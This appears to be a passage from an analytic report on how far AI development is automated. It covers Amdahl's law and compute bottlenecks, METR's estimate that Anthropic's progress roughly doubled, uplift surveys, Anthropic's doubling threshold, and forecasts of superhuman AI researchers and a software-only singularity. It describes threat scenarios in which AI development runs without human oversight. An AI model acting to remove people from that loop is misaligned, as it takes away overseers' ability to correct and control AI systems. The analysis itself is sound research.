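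Outside evaluators would help more. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor measures like the index. The public might still see little of what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to protect information that could help competitors.

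The index also provides little evidence about the rest of the industry. Anthropic has rebuilt its working methods around its own agents, so its score may be unusually high, and labs have no common method that would allow a comparison. *When AI Builds AI*, a January report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially and publish industry-wide totals. This would protect each lab's secrets, but the totals could hide how close the most automated lab was to running without people.

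## How much the remaining human inputs slow the loop

A step that only people can do keeps AI development from running without human inputs. It also affects the speed of development, because whatever depends on that step has to wait for it. Two measures of speed are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. In October 2026 Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12, while METR estimated the company's acceleration at about 2. Staff exaggeration probably explains some of that gap, but a large gap would remain even if every answer were accurate.

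### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of the work ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 hours, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold.

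| Share that AI speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

When AI handles half the work, increasing its speed from 10 to 100 times that of humans raises the overall speedup only from about 1.8 to 2. When it handles 99%, the same increase raises the overall speedup from about 9 to 50. A lab may therefore notice only a moderate effect while it automates most of its work, and a much larger one as it automates the last human steps.

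The limit, 1/(1−p), has the same form as the saving in Friedman's example, where 96% closure cut the mass launched from Earth by a factor of 25. But Friedman's calculation was about mass rather than time, which is the subject of Amdahl's law. A space factory can stockpile years of imported parts and keep running without waiting for deliveries, but people can't judge results before they exist.

The law assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but a lab can change the list and overlap the tasks. People can judge one experiment while agents run the next, and the lab can shift toward projects that need less human attention. Both changes reduce the delay caused by human work, though new supervisory work adds to it.

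### When research also needs compute

A lab with unlimited researchers would still have to run their experiments on the chips it has. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function, and a common kind assumes a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, L is the combined labor of people and AI, C is compute for experiments, and a is the weight on labor. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, extra labor adds almost no output without extra compute. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

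With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

If labor, compute and output all start at 1 and compute stays at 1, ten times as much labor raises output to 1.8, and unlimited labor raises it only to 2. These numbers match the 50% row above because the formula is now Amdahl's law with p = 0.5, where compute is the step that doesn't get faster.

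| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, L^a × C^(1−a), which has no ceiling. An elasticity of 0.8 implies a ceiling of 16, but with ten times the labor it gives nearly the same output as an elasticity of 1, and current measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two.

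Researchers disagree about the true value. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold. The post's formula for research speed is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, though Greenblatt finds a labor exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. In *Updates from METR report*, an essay for Forethought, Davidson (2026) takes compute limits more seriously and finds it plausible that they cap the speedup at several times today's pace. According to an earlier draft by Davidson, some economists think bottlenecks are much stronger.

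The main question is how well skilled labor can make up for scarce chips. Researchers can get more results from the same hardware by designing smaller experiments, stopping failing runs sooner and writing faster code, which suggests a higher elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. But Davidson points out that the benefits of some new algorithms may only be visible at larger scales. In those cases, more thought is a poor substitute for a bigger run.

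Faster research also doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount, because models improve partly through larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. If research goes R times as fast while training compute stays on its old trend, overall progress goes this many times as fast:

(2/3) × R + 1/3

Four times the labor then speeds up research by about 2.15 and overall progress by about 1.75.

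### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on acceleration comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying the company's figures for benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but never asked to try the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

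Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
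| The same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. But the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty.

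METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, the comparison also makes its later pace look more impressive than it should. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated as well.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then continued at the old rate. That explanation fits much less well when the newer internal models are included.

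### How much of it was AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed on how much AI had contributed. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. These accounts could both be true, but only the first is evidence that AI development is getting closer to running without human inputs.

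AI did not produce the doubling alone. METR found that AI working entirely on its own can't yet produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although some researchers saw "signs of life" and thought this could change soon. METR's finding agrees with Anthropic's index, which put none of the company's AI R&D at level 5 in August. A lab can evidently double its pace while people remain involved in all of its AI R&D.

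Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

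The motive for the redactions is reasonable, but they leave readers to take the 80% almost entirely on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the question. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR said that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

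### Does compute already hold research back?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR isn't confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The earlier draft claimed that the doubling ruled such views out. The later wording is better because more hiring or more compute for experiments could also have contributed to the doubling.

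Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute allows a rough test. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited labor could not raise the overall pace above about 1.2 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is about 1.7 times. If AI raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times, an elasticity of 0.25 is far too low, and 0.5 would work only if labor were already close to unlimited. The lower estimate of 1.4 implies that AI raised the pace to about 1.3 times, which is easily consistent with an elasticity of 0.5. Neither figure can be used to choose between elasticities of 0.8 and 1, so the doubling is little evidence of whether compute would stop a tenfold acceleration.

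Davidson argues that if progress really has sped up and AI labor didn't cause it, then the same research effort must be achieving more than it used to, unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up a lot. Easier progress would help a future AI workforce too.

### What people report about their own uplift

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask people, but their answers vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of about 130 Anthropic employees, the median answer was 4. By October the average was about 12 for the company's most capable internal model, but that figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

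Surveys of how AI affects work need to measure speed and value separately. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may barely improve the project, and the researcher would not have built it without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

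Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they knew about an experiment from early 2025 in which developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR could see public work by two of the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

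Another approach avoids asking anybody. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred uplift from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, code output has grown by a factor M, and other work goes no faster, a Cobb-Douglas model gives:

uplift = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, uplift is √8, or about 2.8. It depends very little on the elasticity between coding and a researcher's other work (a different elasticity from the one between labor and compute), staying within 3% of 2.8 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. If coding can't replace other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets easier, so coding must have become far more than 8 times faster for output to rise eightfold. If it can, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speedup produces the same output.

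Kwa lowers the central estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. That estimate still depends on the new code being comparable to the old. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, as data from METR's early-2025 experiment very roughly suggest, uplift falls to about 2. Anthropic's own warning about line counts implies that some of the extra code may also be of little use. However, even a 1.3-fold speedup on everything except coding would raise the original estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

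| Evidence from 2026 | What it measures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview | Working faster at everything | 1.55 |
| METR's survey, February to April | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 |
| Kwa's inference, second quarter | Research output, from coding agents alone | 2.5 |
| METR's survey, February to April | Speed on tasks | 3 |
| Anthropic staff poll, March | Own output | 4 |
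| Anthropic Slack polls, October | Speed at own work | 12 |

Models improved a lot between the spring and October, so the last figure isn't directly comparable to the others. Amdahl's law still gives a reason to doubt that figure. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. If that share measures working time, and those tasks took people no time, the other 74% would have to go about nine times faster for the overall speedup to reach 12x. That seems unlikely for work that people mostly still directed closely, even with two more months of automation.

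### Why a tenfold uplift might only double the pace

"Ten times more productive" can mean several things. Greenblatt distinguishes a company whose staff do everything ten times faster from one with ten times as many staff. The faster company gets much more done, because adding people also adds meetings and duplicated effort. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

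Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backward:

1. Training compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly 4 to 9.
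3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the higher pace takes more and more labor, so after several months the necessary uplift may be about 10.

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Estimate | Uplift needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 | Research speed only, without growth in training compute |
| Greenblatt | About 5.3 | Includes training compute, ignores the loss of easy ideas |
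| The AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 | Similar to Greenblatt's, with different constants |
| Cotra | About 10 | Includes the loss of easy ideas |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Around 40 | Ten times the uplift it then observed, by a method it has not published |

The uplift needed to double the pace depends heavily on the weight given to labor. In Greenblatt's formula, it is 3.7 if the exponent on labor is 0.7 instead of 0.55, and about 21 if the exponent is 0.3.

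Cotra remarks that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 in Anthropic's polls. The agreement is weak support for either number, since the final step from 4–9 to 10 is a guess and the polls are unreliable. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 gives an acceleration of nearly 3, at the top of METR's range, while an acceleration of 1.7 requires an uplift of only about 4. The true uplift for October may well lie between 4 and 12.

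Greenblatt had expected much less. An uplift of 1.55 implies an acceleration of about 1.2, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt forecast between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. As Cotra paraphrases the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

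Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In April it described its acceleration as "well short" of a doubling. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported. In early November, it warned in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, and it has since announced that it has met it.

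The disagreement is mainly about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report had a central estimate of the acceleration just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra was more confident, and read the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it before the company said so.

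METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration can't settle the date, because METR used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was slow for Anthropic, comparing with the fastest earlier rate would give a lower number. But if AI was already helping in 2025, comparing with a period before that help could give a higher one. How much of the acceleration AI must account for is also open to interpretation. A 1.9-fold acceleration that is 80% due to AI falls short of a doubling caused by AI alone, but the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause.

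Missing the exact date by a few months matters more if each new model arrives sooner than the last, as may now be happening. Kwa is also concerned that the threshold excludes growth in compute, which speeds up research too. In Kwa's example, compute for research grows eightfold over two years while uplift rises to about 3.5. Research then goes about five times as fast before AI's contribution reaches the twofold mark.

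The threshold also measures the speed of AI development, so a lab that ran entirely without people but no faster than before would not meet it. Anthropic met it while people still supervised everything Claude led.

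## Forecasts of full closure

Forecasts of when AI development, or work in general, will be automated range from early 2027 to 2040. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events under similar names. Comparing two forecasts requires knowing which boundary each assumes, which inputs AI would have to supply, and what would have to be true on the forecast date for the forecaster to be wrong.

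It also matters whether a forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do or how labs will use them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several meanings of "timelines", including the time until a system with particular abilities exists and the time until humans are "functionally out of the loop" in AI R&D. A lab could build such a system well before humans were out of the loop if its rules kept people in charge.

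### Two dates in 2028

In *Import AI 455*, Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark's evidence is nearly all about software, so the forecast covers only a lab's software work. Anthropic also excludes chips when it describes an AI that develops its own successor "given enough compute".

Clark uses the phrase "no-human-involved", which describes practice, but the definition requires only the ability, a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". If a lab has such a system in December 2028 but still requires a person to approve every run, Clark could consider the forecast correct, while a reader who took "no-human-involved" literally would consider it wrong.

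Clark's main reason for the forecast is that AI can already do most of the engineering, which produces most of the progress. Clark was less sure about AI's creativity, and thought it had produced nothing as striking as Move 37, a famously original move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. That doubt seems weaker after this autumn's results in mathematics, although people posed the problems. Clark also expects that within a year or two a small model will train its successor from end to end, before a frontier model does. If that hasn't happened by the middle of 2028, the larger forecast will look doubtful.

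OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but it gives no probability of meeting it. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by then. Since OpenAI expects this researcher to work under human supervision, it could meet the target while people still chose every project. It would also be hard to show that OpenAI had missed the target, because OpenAI decides what counts as meeting it, as it did for the intern.

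AI company leaders' predictions have a fairly good record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected less progress than there was. The leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which is a guess, a target that was 18 months away in September 2026 would be reached between March 2028 and March 2031.

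### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts most sharply. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

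A SAR exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. A SAR therefore has to supply every vital research input, or research would stall without people. But people might still add a lot to what the AI could do alone, and the company would then have reason to keep them. The definition also covers only research, so the company could still depend on investors, a board and chip factories.

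The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it won't count as wrong if labs or governments adopt one of the pacing proposals and no SAR exists at the end of 2027.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was the biggest single reason for the change. The group takes it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and even Kokotajlo's version of its August model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. It then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

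| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift gained per point of AI capability keeps growing as it has recently | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift continues its trend | Mid-2028 |

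These methods rely heavily on measurements of one company, Anthropic, over a short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's figures are unusual or too high, most of the dates are too early. The February date also depends on extreme assumptions, because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. It moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

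The group's dates have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed. That update came less than three months before the November revision.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress toward automating AI research, which is weak evidence about the step from there to TED-AI. That step may need data from fields outside AI. Tadepalli also argues that AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR suggests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute, and a lab whose researchers get faster has good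 reason to give them more of it. By Greenblatt's formula, twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implies would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI.

Tadepalli also argues from how much compute researchers would give up to keep their AI. Under the same formula, a lab with a sevenfold uplift would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30%, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. This excludes the uplift GPT-5.2 already gave over having no AI.

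### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. The first prediction concerns a lab's software work and the second concerns all expert work, so the first could come true even if the second does not.

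AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high school competitions, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is automating proofs but shows very little sign of producing powerful questions. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas a lab mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model. Working through a long list of well-posed questions is therefore worth more to a lab than to mathematicians.

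*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the objection that someone has to decide what "better" means. It argues that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which Patel funded, found that better data explained more of the improvement than better network designs did, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can filter data and generate synthetic text without experts from other fields.

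This is a good argument about pretraining, but labs still pay lawyers and other professionals for post-training data. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker where experiments give noisy results.

### Erdil's 2040

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, which means Erdil sees an even chance that it comes earlier. "Full automation" most naturally means the automation of all work, including physical work, which is the widest of the four boundaries.

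Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, the software loop keeps accelerating without more chips or outside data, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that the resulting speedup would remove other weaknesses, such as models' need for so much data.

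Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Who disagrees with whom

| Forecast | Boundary | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: 60% or more by the end of 2028 | A lab's software work | No system that could plausibly build its successor alone |
| OpenAI: March 2028 | Research tasks, under supervision | No system that OpenAI is willing to call an AI researcher |
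| Lifland and colleagues: SAR likely in 2027 | A lab's research | The best human researchers without AI still beat AI alone, and nobody deliberately slowed down |
| Patel: within a couple of years | A lab's research | The best people are still better at AI research in 2029 |
| Patel: by 2030 | All expert work | Experts in some fields still outperform AI |
| Erdil: median of 2040 | The whole economy | Strictly, no single outcome, since a median allows for both earlier and later dates |

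The forecasts range from 2027 to 2040 mostly because they are about different events. A SAR could arrive in 2027 and people could still be assembling lithography machines in 2039, in which case both Lifland and Erdil would have forecast well. Clark's forecast is also compatible with a SAR in 2027, because it gives only a latest date.

Some forecasters do disagree about the same event. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, which differs slightly from the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives that about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%, but both told Patel that the world needs a plan for it.

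### Extending Anthropic's index

Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. In the version Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year.

The public figures are enough for a rough calculation. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the February figure was 1%, the share rose by 25 points in six months, or about 4.2 points a month. On a straight line, the remaining 74 points would take:

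74 / 4.17 = 17.8 months

That gives early February 2028. But new methods often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hard cases remain. In the simplest S-curve, the odds, s/(1 − s) for a share s, grow by a constant factor each month. Claude's odds rose from 0.010 to 0.351, growing about 1.8-fold a month. The table counts from mid-August and includes two less favorable cases, one where the monthly gain halves and one where the S-curve levels off at 60%.

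| Growth after August 2026 | Claude leads 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| Straight line, half the monthly gain | July 2027 | March 2029 | July 2029 |
| S-curve toward 100% | October 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| S-curve toward 60% | November 2026 | Never | Never |

All four lines start from the same two measurements, but the date for 99% ranges from May 2027 to never. A few more months of data would help distinguish them. By mid-November, for example, the first S-curve would have reached about 67% and the second about 50%. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate to slow down.

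A bigger problem is that these dates are for level 4, where people still supervise. Closure requires level 5, which stood at zero in August, and one data point is not enough to project a trend. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers.

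### If acceleration compounds

Cotra extrapolates the speed of progress instead of AI's share of the work. Better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A toy example with invented assumptions shows how the date can be so near. Call the progress that AI used to make in a year one "old year". Suppose progress now runs at twice the old rate, and the rate doubles after every old year of progress. The first old year takes 6 months, the next 3, the next 1.5, and so on:

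6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

In theory, unlimited progress fits into one year. The next table changes the assumption and shows how long ten years' worth of progress at the old pace would take.

| What happens to the rate of progress | Time for ten old years |
|---|---|
| It doubles after every old year | 12 months |
| Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much progress as the last | 17 months |
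| Each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last | 20 months |
| It doubles once more, then levels off | 33 months |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 60 months |

An acceleration that levels off delays the result by years, compared with months for harder research. A lower starting acceleration also delays it. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's acceleration were only 1.3, and from there the series in the first row adds up to about 18 months instead of 12. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Davidson that also gives about a year to superintelligence, but only if a software-only singularity happens, which Erdil disputes.

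### Why the same data can support both sides

In July 2025, CSET held a workshop on automated AI R&D for people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works. CSET describes four of these models. The last column of the table suggests a result that would be hard to explain under each one.

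| Model | What happens as AI takes over tasks | Hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster progress soon overcomes each remaining bottleneck | AI does nearly all the work, but progress gets no faster |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but each gain in AI takes too much additional research | Progress keeps accelerating without extra compute |
| Amdahl's law | People still do certain tasks, which limit the pace | AI chooses good research programs unaided |
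| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | AI takes over the new work as fast as the old |

If the index reached 80% next spring, someone who believes in the explosion model would expect labs to automate the last 20% soon. Someone who believes in Amdahl's law would answer that labs automated the easy tasks first and have now reached the hard ones. Poor results can also be read both ways. In CSET's example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side blamed limited intelligence and the other blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. CSET concludes that new data may not settle the argument in advance.

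Some observations would still be more useful than a higher total. CSET ranks AI R&D work in levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy, and suggests measuring how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. Labs could also record how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. If people keep taking on new tasks that agents can't do, that would be evidence for the "expanding pie" view.

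If automation already drives progress, the most automated labs should be pulling ahead. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind has instead caught up in public models, although its automation results look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. The comparison may be different for the labs' unreleased models.

CSET suggests tracking sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task, to find out whether automated AI research would soon lead to AI that can do everything else. Kokotajlo's expectation becomes more plausible if sample efficiency improves quickly as labs automate their research, but Tadepalli's objection gets stronger if systems still need a large new dataset for every new field.

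The most decisive evidence may come late. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs of the ladder and warns that there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation.
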